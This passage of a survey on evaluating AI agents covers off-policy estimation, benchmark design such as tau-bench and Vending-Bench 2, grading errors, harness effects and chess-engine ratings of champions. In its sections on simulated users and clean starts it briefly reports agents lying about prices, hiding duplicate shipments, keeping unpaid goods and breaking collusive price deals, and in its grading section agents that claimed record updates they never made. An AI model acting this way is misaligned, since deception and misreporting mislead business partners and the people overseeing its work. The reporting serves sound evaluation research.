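Cai and colleagues replace the product with the geometric mean of its factors to keep training stable. An evaluator can't do the same when estimating J(π), because the averaged weights approach the same constant for every run as the text gets longer, which moves the estimate back toward the logging policy's own result.

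A better estimator can't solve the problem either. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator when the state is the full history. The minimum depends on the randomness remaining in the result at each step, multiplied by the squared weight up to that step. Suppose every run in the 20-step example has an even chance of success, decided after the last step, but the analyst doesn't know this. With 10,000 records, the standard error of any unbiased estimate is at least 0.70, on a success rate that lies between 0 and 1. Estimates from a fitted model can vary less, but Jiang and Li warn that their bias is generally hard to measure from data.

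The minimum is lower when different histories can lead to the same state, so giving the agent a shorter state may help. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's full history with a summary that a small Python program updates after every step. They searched for programs that kept the summary short without lowering the agent's success rate. This cut the agent's average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. The success rate rose by 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 5.3, so there was no clear change.

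If an agent acts only on such a summary, two histories with the same summary can share a weight. Chittepu and colleagues chose their programs to preserve the agent's success rate, but importance weighting also requires that histories with the same summary have the same prospects under any given action. Two servers might both have the summary "site down, backup taken" even though one of the backups is corrupt. If the new agent corrupts its backups more often than the old one did, the shared weight makes the new agent look too good. Before using summaries this way, an evaluator should check whether recorded runs with the same summary continue in similar ways.

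### States the logging policy never visits

Marginalised weights still require records that cover the situations the new agent reaches. If the new agent moves customer data to another database before each update and the old agent never did, even a million of the old agent's runs contain no information about what happens when a move fails halfway. Xie and colleagues note that no estimator is guaranteed to approach the right answer as data grows unless the logging policy sometimes reaches every state the target policy reaches.

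Without extra data, an analyst can still give a range for the new agent's success rate. Suppose the new agent would leave the recorded states in 10% of its runs, and 72% of all its runs would succeed without leaving them. Its success rate is then between 72% and 82%. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) calculates the lower end of such a range by counting rewards only until the new agent first does something the records don't cover. This gives a lower bound on the agent's value if no reward is negative. The method is less helpful for counting harmful events, because a developer needs to know the most harm the agent might do, and a lower bound gives only the least.

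Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that average outcomes change only gradually between similar cases, and uses this to calculate upper and lower limits for the uncovered ones. In two partly simulated tests, the true values lay within the limits, and the ranges were narrower than without the assumption. This approach is hard to apply to setup decisions, because two servers that differ only in whether a backup exists can have very different outcomes.

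Analysts can also evaluate a different policy whose choices are closer to those in the records. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, describes this option. The sepsis researchers did this by mixing their new policy with the local doctors' behavior.

### Choosing extra trials with CAD

If a few real runs are possible, Liu and colleagues, who built the ADWM simulator, suggest ranking agents in simulation first and then running only those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart. When there is a single agent to evaluate, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) instead choose which situations the extra runs should reach. They call this method Flow-Constrained Audit Design (CAD) and describe it in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*.

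CAD starts with a measure of how badly the data match the target's own visits:

mismatch = Σ d(s, a | π)² / q(s, a)

Here d(s, a | π) is the share of the target's visits that involve state s and action a, and q(s, a) is the corresponding share in the logs and extra trials combined. The mismatch is 1 if the two shares are equal for every state and action, and becomes very large if the target often visits state-action pairs that are rare in the data. It also equals the average squared weight, so dividing the number of independent visits by the mismatch gives the effective sample size.

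Suppose that each run counts as one visit, and that the target meets a crisis in half of its runs but the logging policy in only 1%. With 900 logged runs, the mismatch is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 = 25.3, so the logs are worth about 36 runs of the target. The evaluator can add 100 more runs. If the target carries them out, 50 reach a crisis, and the 1,000 runs together are worth about 220. If all 100 reach a crisis, the total is worth about 390. The target's own trials add less because half of them are calm runs, which the logs already contain in large numbers.

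An evaluator often can't start a trial in the middle of a crisis, because the agent has to get there first. CAD therefore considers only patterns of visits x that the environment allows. For every state s, they must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × d₀(s) + γ × Σ x(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the total share of visits to s over all actions. On the right, d₀(s) is the chance of starting in s, and the last sum adds the arrivals from every other state and action. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later visits. If a pattern satisfies these equations, a policy can produce it by taking action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for s. A standard solver can therefore find the best pattern, which can then be converted into a policy for the trials.

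The chances P are unknown at the start, so CAD works in rounds:

1. Estimate P from all the data so far. If nobody has tried an action in some state, assume that every next state is equally likely.
2. Use this estimate and the target's action probabilities to calculate how often the target would visit each state.
3. Solve for the best pattern of new visits and convert it into a policy.
4. Run that policy for this round's share of the trials and add the results to the data.

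Li and colleagues used three rounds. After the last one, they applied marginalised importance sampling to the logs and trials together.

### How well CAD worked

Li and colleagues tested CAD in three environments. In the first, an agent moves around a grid of 15 squares and has to get past a wall to reach a goal. The logging policy moves mostly at random and rarely gets past the wall, whereas the target policy heads for the goal. The second is LunarLander, a rocket-landing simulation. The target is a trained landing policy modified to fire the left engine 20% of the time when near the ground, regardless of the original policy's choice. In the third, the logs are recordings of human drivers from Waymo, and the target is a trained driving policy that loses reward if it leaves the road or overlaps another object. The extra driving trials took place in a simulator.

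The table gives the root-mean-square error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The true value is 3.0 in the grid world and about 14 in LunarLander.

| Environment | Logged runs | Extra trials | Logs only | Random trials | Target's own trials | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Grid world | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
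| LunarLander | 1,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

In the grid world, the error from the logs alone is nearly as large as the value being estimated, and five well-chosen trials remove most of it. CAD helps most when trials are scarce. With 200 trials in the grid world or on the road, running the target works about as well as CAD. In the last row, running the target does slightly better, though the difference is within the noise.

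CAD's advantage lasted longer in LunarLander, but even with 200 trials its typical error was about a third of the true value. More logs didn't reliably reduce its error there. With 5,000 logged runs and 10 trials, CAD's error was 8.4, slightly worse than the 8.2 for a doubly robust estimate from the logs alone. On the driving data, though, doubly robust estimates had errors above 10, hundreds of times larger than those in the table.

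Li and colleagues did not include a comparison with simply running the target a few hundred times and averaging the results, which requires neither the logs nor a model of the states. All the methods in the table use the logs, so the experiments don't show at what point this plain average becomes good enough.

They also proved an error bound for CAD, but it is too loose to explain the good results. The bound includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. They set it to 10⁻⁶ in the grid world, which makes a single term of the bound larger than 10¹¹.

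### What CAD needs to know about the agent

CAD doesn't need the logging policy's action probabilities because it counts the recorded visits directly. But the evaluator must know the target's probability of choosing each action in each state. This is realistic for a small landing policy. For a language agent, these probabilities are often unavailable or hard to calculate, which is also a problem for whole-run weights.

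An evaluator could estimate these probabilities by showing the agent the same saved state many times and counting its choices, without carrying them out. With 100 repetitions, the estimate for an action the agent takes half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points. But if the agent skips the backup once in 1,000 times, there is a 90% chance that it won't skip it in any of the 100 repetitions. The calculation would then leave out the crises that follow a skipped backup.

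The method also needs a manageable number of states. Li and colleagues grouped similar states into 160 clusters in LunarLander and 40 in the driving test. For each action, all visits to a cluster share one weight, so a cluster that mixes crises with and without a backup can give a wrong estimate, for the same reason as a summary that omits a corrupt backup. For a language agent, someone would have to decide which texts to group together.

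Carrying out the trials may also be difficult. The policy that CAD produces differs from both the old and new agents, and nobody has tested it. CAD's formula doesn't account for the damage a trial could do, so in a live system the evaluator would have to forbid some actions or run the trials in a copy of the system. Where the logs contain little data, CAD distributes trials roughly according to how often the target would visit each state, so rare dangerous states get very few.

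### When there is too little evidence to give a score

Extra trials of this kind don't help with states that the new agent rarely visits. Zhu and Chang dealt with this problem in the simulation where 17 of 72 combinations of policy component and demand level drew too little traffic. CAD would send few trials to these combinations, and running the policy longer would add data only slowly. Zhu and Chang's "Refuse, Decompose, Refresh" protocol withholds a score in such cases.

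The first part, refusing, relies on a rule they fixed in advance. They collected fault-free data in 15 batches and accepted a combination only if at least 14 batches had enough data about it. To look for a fault, they compared each batch with one of 15 current batches, and required enough data on both sides of at least 14 pairs. Checking each side separately wouldn't ensure this, because if each side had one batch with too little data and those batches were in different pairs, only 13 usable pairs would remain. The requirement on pairs removed one more combination, which left 54 of the 72.

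Suppose the evaluator finds no fault in any of the 54 states tested. A report of "0 faults in 72" would be misleading, because nobody tested the other 18, and the agent could be at fault in all of them. Reporting "no fault in 54, and 18 not evaluated" lets readers decide whether to look further. To test the missing 18, the evaluator could place the agent directly in them, as a fixed test suite does.

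A finding of no fault is weak evidence if the test was unlikely to detect one. Zhu and Chang planted faults in all 54 combinations in two series of tests, by slightly changing some of the policy's actions. When a fault affected 15% of a component's normal traffic, they detected none of the 54 in either series. At 50% of traffic they detected 37 in one series and 35 in the other, and at 95% they detected all 54 in both. The amount of traffic affected predicted detection better than the share of the component they had changed, because a large fault in a part the policy rarely uses affects very little traffic.

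The second part of the protocol, decomposing, means reporting the answer to each question separately. One question is how often the test finds a fault where there is none. Zhu and Chang had no false alarms among 20 fault-free components, but a true rate of 13.9% would still give this result one time in 20. They therefore reported 13.9% as the upper limit, which was below the 20% they had decided to tolerate. They based the limit on the 20 components because several of the 54 combinations belong to the same component and aren't independent, so using the combinations would have made the limit look lower.

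Refreshing is necessary because the policy's traffic changes with demand. Zhu and Chang set up a monitor using data from the middle of three demand levels, then tested it on fault-free data from all three. It raised an alarm for 15 of 15 batches at low demand, none at middle demand and 14 of 15 at high demand. These alarms reflected a real change in conditions, though counting them all as false because the data were fault-free would give a false-alarm rate of 64%. After such an alarm, their protocol rechecks which combinations have enough data. They tried this step only with the original data, which tests the software but not whether fresh data would correct an outdated assessment.

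Published safety figures can also count untested cases as safe. *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on everyday tasks, reports that 17.1% of 84,600 attempts failed at least one safety criterion. But that total includes attempts at tasks with no safety criteria, which couldn't count as failures. If these made up a third of the attempts, for example, the failure rate on the rest would be about 26%.

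An agent may also appear safe because it isn't capable enough to reach the point where it could do harm. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, avoids this problem by adding a hazard to each of several tasks that the agent can already complete. The agent still reached the goal every time, but it broke at least one of the added safety rules in 37.8% of runs. A lack of ability therefore can't explain why it broke none of them in the other 62.2%.

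## Benchmarks that let the agent act from start to finish

An evaluator who can run the new agent many times doesn't need importance weights. In a closed-loop benchmark, the agent acts from the first step to the last, so its average score is a direct estimate of J(π). The designer fixes the starting state, the task, how the simulated world or user responds, the available tools and the length of the run, and the rest is up to the agent. Tests on live websites and benchmarks built on the strategy game Civilization work this way.

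### Customer service: the τ-bench family

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model following a script, and uses tools to look up and change records. In one script that Steel.dev reproduces, a shy customer asks to return a portable charger, then, before confirming, decides to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet as well.

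The order of the agent's actions affects what it can do later. If the shop accepts only one return request per order, an agent that files the request as soon as it hears about the charger can no longer return the other two items. It could have returned all three by first asking whether the customer had anything else to return. The benchmark scores the result mainly by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one, so the agent gets no credit for a friendly conversation if the records are wrong.

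Later versions leave more to the agent. In τ²-bench, from June 2025, the customer can also act, and Sierra tests whether the agent can guide the customer toward a shared goal. In τ-Knowledge, from March 2026, the agent works for a fictional financial company with 698 internal documents. It has to decide what to search for and when it has read enough to act. The average task involves 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of tasks in March, and GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% in May.

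τ-Voice uses the original tasks in spoken form. Every two seconds, a separate language model decides whether the simulated caller should interrupt, give way or murmur in agreement. Sierra reports that the best voice agent improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents reached about 85%.

### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent has $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

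The agent chooses its suppliers, its products and what to put in its notes and reminders. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, and a reliable one may go out of business. Finding a second supplier in January is a precaution that takes effort and earns nothing until the first supplier closes.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs estimates, as cited by Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, far more than any of these models did.

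In a version called the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The effect of a setup decision like this proposal depends on whether the rivals believe it, so a test on single emails couldn't measure that effect.

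Andon Labs went further in December 2026 and let agents choose which business to run, with real money and real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' results page, shows that Claude's five businesses made 11 sales and lost about $203 each. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Over 77 hours, profit mostly measures how little an agent spends, since few businesses could earn back their starting costs in that time.

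### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in turn-based games it has never seen, without explaining the rules or the goal. The designers fix the games and the available moves, while the agent decides what to try first, which rules to infer from the results and what to remember. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent that explores carelessly scores lower even if it finishes. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public.

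Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's method of managing long conversations. With the latter software and its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

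### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs by the same agent can end very differently, because a small early difference affects everything that follows. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested the original version of the vending simulation and found that every model had runs that broke down. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and others got stuck in long loops about something irrelevant and rarely recovered. The breakdowns weren't clearly related to when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

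For a task that an agent either passes or fails, a simple 95% interval for the success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent runs. For the difference between two agents with n runs each, the terms p × (1 − p) / n for both agents go under the same square root. Suppose that one agent succeeds in 60% of its runs and another in 70%.

| Runs per agent | Interval for 60% | Interval for 70% | Interval for the difference |
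|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 to 81 | 50 to 90 | −19 to 39 |
| 100 | 50 to 70 | 61 to 79 | −3 to 23 |
| 200 | 53 to 67 | 64 to 76 | 1 to 19 |
| 350 | 55 to 65 | 65 to 75 | 3 to 17 |

With 100 runs each, the evaluator can't rule out that the agents are equally good. With about 173 or more runs each, the interval for the difference excludes zero if the observed gap is the full 10 points, but chance will make the observed gap smaller about half the time. The evaluator needs about 350 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

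Few developers can pay for that many long runs. One simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, so 350 would cost $283,500. Andon Labs ran each of its three new models six times. On the leaderboard, Astra's balance is $4,333 higher than Claude Opus 5's, with ±$1,074 listed for Astra and ±$2,094 for Opus 5. If the ± figures are standard errors, Astra's lead is 1.8 standard errors and could still be luck. If they describe the spread of single runs, the lead is about four standard errors and almost certainly real. Claude Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that gap is smaller than the ± for Opus 5 alone, so it is hard to tell whether the newer model is worse at this task.

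Repeating the same few tasks doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* reports a pass rate of 28.0% for GPT-6 Astra on 30 programming tasks, with an interval from 13.3% to 42.0%. The simple formula with n = 30 gives nearly the same range. More runs would measure Astra's pass rate on these 30 tasks more precisely, but a developer would learn little from them about how it does on other tasks.

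An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. One agent that scores 70% might always solve the same 70% of tasks, while another might have a 70% chance on every task. τ-bench therefore also reports pass^k, the share of tasks an agent would solve in all k attempts. With k = 4, the first agent still scores 70%, but the second scores only 24%. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, which requires 20 successes in a row. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every attempt would achieve that on 36% of tasks.

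### Simulated people

Simulated users limit how realistic a benchmark can be. The τ-bench script covers only what the designer expected the agent to ask. If the agent suggests something else, such as repairing the charger, the language model playing the customer has to improvise, and it may agree to things a real customer would refuse. An unusual agent causes more improvisation than an ordinary one, so its score is less trustworthy even though both face the same script. Steel.dev warns that a different user simulator can change an agent's score, but doesn't measure how large the change is for agents with unusual habits.

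In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was available to the model at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. A real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or know that nobody sells soda at that price. If simulated suppliers believe such claims too easily, the benchmark rewards lying more than a real market would and makes honest agents look like worse negotiators than they are.

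To check this, an evaluator could have people play the customers and suppliers in a sample of runs. The sample should include the agents that behave most unusually, because a simulator that works well with ordinary agents may fail with unusual ones.

### Scoring rules that miss valid routes

An agent that chooses its own steps may finish with a result the designer did not expect. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert judgments of 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks with the results of automatic scoring. The benchmarks' official rules counted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful as successes. On one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that the park was Acadia National Park, and was marked as failing because the rule accepted only the name.

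Such errors matter more because they affected some agents more than others. The table gives success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common kinds of website.

| Agent | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

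Grading by rules lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only 3.8, which reversed their order. Replacing the rules with a language-model judge did not correct the order, because the judge was too generous to Qwen2.5-VL. Across all five benchmarks, no judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures according to the experts. Judges often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. When an agent put a box of cereal in the shopping cart but never bought it, the judge wrote that the agent had completed the purchase. The judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may be misled less often.

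Checking records avoids many of these errors. ThinkingBox compares the final state of the software's records with what the task required, including any side effects, so the wording of the agent's last message doesn't matter. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool to do it, and others that skipped mandatory compliance checks. A program can find both faults by searching the log. But a check on the final state can still reject a valid solution if several end states would satisfy the customer and the designer listed only one.

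### Clean starts and undisturbed worlds

Most benchmarks restore the starting state after every task, so that changes made in one test don't affect the next. This also removes the long-term effects of the agent's decisions. If a customer-service agent leaves a confusing note on an account, the next agent to open that account may make a mistake, but in the benchmark nobody opens it again. SlopCodeBench preserves these effects in coding tasks by keeping the agent's files from one stage to the next.

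A simulated year is too short to show some consequences of an agent's choices. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. A supplier that found out in month 14 might refuse further orders, but by then the benchmark has already recorded the balance, and the next run starts with suppliers that have no history with the agent.

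Simulated websites also tend to work perfectly, so an agent rarely has to recover from anything except its own mistakes. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026) added failures to three existing web benchmarks. The tool intercepts the traffic between the agent and the website and alters it, for example to imitate a common web failure, an attack or a change in the page's content (*WAREX* preprint, 2025). The agent and the benchmark need no new code. Success rates fell significantly on all three.

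Kara and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on runs that included a failure and a recovery. Its recovery rate improved by 88.9% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 10%, for example, into about 19%. Agents can therefore learn to recover from failures, but developers have little reason to teach them if the benchmark never disrupts the agent's run.

Added failures affect careful and careless agents alike, as the power failures did in the server example, where agent A moved ahead of the other agent once failures were frequent enough. If an evaluator adds failures far more often than they occur on real websites, the benchmark could favor an agent that repairs damage well over one that avoids it. Reporting results with and without added failures lets each buyer weight the two scores by how often their own systems fail.

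### Did the setup or the later work fail?

A developer can't tell what to fix from one final number. A low balance in Vending-Bench 2 might come from an expensive supplier chosen in the first week or from months of forgotten orders. Andon Labs found that the best models tended to get good prices from suppliers and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The prices depend largely on setup, and steady tool use has more to do with later work, but the balance combines them. In the real-money version, Claude's business selling same-day funeral programs lost $503, and we can't tell from the loss alone whether the idea was bad or the agent sold the programs badly.

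The crossed design that handed one agent's work to another would separate the two. An evaluator could save every simulation on day 60, with its contracts, stock, notes and cash, and let each agent continue from each saved state. If a weak agent did much better from a strong agent's saved state than from its own, its setup was at fault. With two agents, this doubles the number of continuations, and each comparison needs enough of them to keep the intervals above narrow.

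An evaluator can get a first indication more easily from logs, by recording when the agent chose its main supplier, what it paid and how often it ran out of stock, then checking whether these figures predict the final balance. As with the openings of coding agents, though, a correlation could arise just because stronger models do everything better.

### Scoring a model or a whole agent system

The software around a model, often called the harness, supplies its instructions, manages its memory and carries out its tool calls. Developers don't always say which harness produced a score. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that coding results are published with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools. Marie considered the ranking implied by scores published in one week of September 2026 misleading. It placed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above GPT-6 and far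 above Claude Fable 5.1.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a score applies to a declared combination of model, harness, environment and budget. Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same harness, the difference is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each developer built its own harness, the difference is between complete systems, and better memory software could account for all four points. Zhu and colleagues want leaderboards to rank these two kinds of comparison separately.

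Zhu and colleagues defend the common harness against the objection that evaluators should test only complete products because those are what customers use. They agree that product tests show which system to install, but argue that developers also need a shared harness to tell whether a gain came from the model or from the engineering around it. A harness built for one company's model isn't necessarily suitable, because swapping in another model may test how well that model fits the harness.

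On Terminal-Bench's science benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0% of the tasks and GLM 5.3 solved 8.1%, both in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22.4% in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in different harnesses, so their scores compare whole systems. The gap between Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 is closer to a comparison of models, but some of it may be because Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models.

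The harness can have a very large effect. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
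| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting appears to matter a great deal in the middle column but hardly at all in the right-hand column. The two harnesses also test different setup decisions. In the standard harness, the model may lose a rule that it discovers but doesn't write down, so the score partly reflects skill at taking notes. That skill matters less with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize now publishes the standard result to compare models and the Provider Adapter result to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Results on other tasks can depend much less on the harness, as with the software repairs that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied.

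The dispute is harder to settle when agents choose or build their own tools. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check those predictions against the game. Zhu and colleagues' rule for comparing models is to hold the tools fixed. But forbidding new tools removes from the test a setup decision that the agent would make in real use, while allowing them means that two models that start in the same harness will soon be working with different tools.

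In reply to another objection, Zhu and colleagues say that a fair comparison between models requires matched conditions but not identical runs. This suggests a solution, which is to count the tools available at the start as part of the harness and whatever the model builds from them during a run as part of its behavior. The evaluator then has to declare whether the working folder starts empty, since a model that keeps its maze solver for the next game also benefits from earlier runs.

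The tools available at the start can still change which model ranks higher. Suppose model X completes 60% of tasks with only a browser and 62% when it can also run code, while model Y completes 55% and 75%. Adding code execution reverses the ranking, and both rankings are correct for their conditions. An evaluator who wants to predict how a model will do in a particular company should offer the tools the company will offer and let the model decide which to use.

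## What chess, Go and Civilization show about judging decisions

Chess researchers judged individual decisions within long games well before software agents existed. A chess game gives one result after dozens of moves, and Regan (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional may play only 50 games a year. Those games contain about 1,500 important decisions, so scoring moves gives a much larger sample than counting wins.

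Analysts usually judge chess moves with an engine, a program that plays chess and evaluates positions. Engines give evaluations in pawns, so +1.00 is an advantage worth about one extra pawn. The loss on a move is the evaluation of the engine's top-rated move minus that of the move played. A player's average error is the mean of these losses.

Judging players by average error favors those who steer into simple positions. When few pieces are left and several safe moves are available, even a careless choice does little harm. In a sharp attack, a single plausible move can lose the game. Two equally skilled players will therefore have different average errors if one exchanges pieces early and the other looks for complications.

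This matters because human opponents make mistakes. A complicated move that lowers the attacker's evaluation by 0.2 pawns may lead the defender to lose a whole piece, but the attacker's average error includes only the 0.2. If the evaluations were exact and the opponent never made mistakes, the losses in a player's own games would add up to exactly what the player gave away, by the performance difference lemma.

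### Comparing the world champions

Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), used average error to compare 14 world champions who mostly never met. They used the chess engine Crafty to analyze more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 games in championship matches since 1886. Crafty searched 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), or 13 in the endgame. They started at move 12 because later champions had better opening theory, and left out moves in positions that were already clearly won or lost, where players often choose safety over the best move.

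Guid and Bratko knew that playing style would affect the results, so they also measured how complex each position was. They had the chess engine Crafty search each position 2 plies deep, then 3, and so on up to 12. Each time its preferred move changed, they added the difference in evaluation between the best and second-best moves to the position's complexity score. A position therefore scores high if deeper searches keep changing the preferred move and the best move is rated well above the second-best. The champions made larger errors in positions with higher scores.

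To correct for style, they sorted each champion's moves by complexity, calculated the average error at each level, and weighted each level by its share of all the champions' moves. This replaces each player's own state distribution with a common one, as a fixed test suite does. The table shows the results for seven of the champions.

| Champion | Average error | Average complexity | Error at common complexity |
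|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.380 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.146 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 | 0.222 |

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average error and the simplest positions. After the correction, he fell to second place behind Vladimir Kramnik. But the correction changed most players' figures very little. Mikhail Tal, famous for wild attacks, was eleventh before and after. This suggests either that style affects average error less than one might expect or that the measure captures only part of what makes a position difficult for a person. Guid and Bratko suggested a psychological study to find out.

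The ranking also depends on which common weights the analyst chooses. Karpov is slightly ahead of Kasparov at average complexity, but Guid and Bratko calculated that Kasparov would be ahead if both played positions as complex as Tal's.

### Was the engine good enough?

Soon after the study appeared, the computer scientist Søren Riis attacked it in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006). Crafty was weaker than most of the champions, and Riis argued that the study measured how closely they played like Crafty. He gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked as errors, including a bishop move by Kasparov that may have been the only way to win but that Crafty scored as a loss of more than two pawns. He predicted that Crafty would rank the strongest engines roughly in reverse order, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty.

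Guid and Bratko replied that a weak judge can still put players in the right order. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability q, and each position has n inferior moves that both are equally likely to choose by mistake. The player gets credit when both find the best move or both make the same mistake, so the measured accuracy is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

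With q = 0.7 and n = 10, players whose true accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are too low, but they rank the players correctly.

The formula assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the player's, which Riis disputed. If the best player's style leads to positions where the engine finds the best move only half the time, that player's measured accuracy falls to 45.5%, below the weakest player's 49.9%.

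Later tests mostly supported Guid and Bratko on the question of engine strength. They repeated the analysis with stronger programs in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (2011), and Capablanca still ranked first among the champions and Steinitz last. The engine made some difference. Rybka 3 placed Kasparov ahead of Karpov and rated Fischer much better than Crafty had. These changes fit Riis's complaint, since his examples of misjudged moves came from Kasparov and Fischer. His prediction about engines was less well supported. In the original study, Crafty had given five strong programs average errors between 0.062 and 0.090, lower than any champion's, although the samples of four to eight games were too small to show whether it ranked those programs correctly.

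Riis also made an objection that applies however good the engine is. In a balanced position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play, so the practical choice depends on which move is most likely to make this opponent go wrong. A reader of the same article added that great players create the kinds of position they want. Guid and Bratko later agreed that players who prefer simple positions tend to get better scores. Average error and results can also diverge widely. In their 2013 analysis, *The quality of play at the Candidates*, Alexander Grischuk had one of the three lowest average errors in the tournament that chose the next title challenger, but he won less than half of the available points.

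### Scoring a move against all the alternatives

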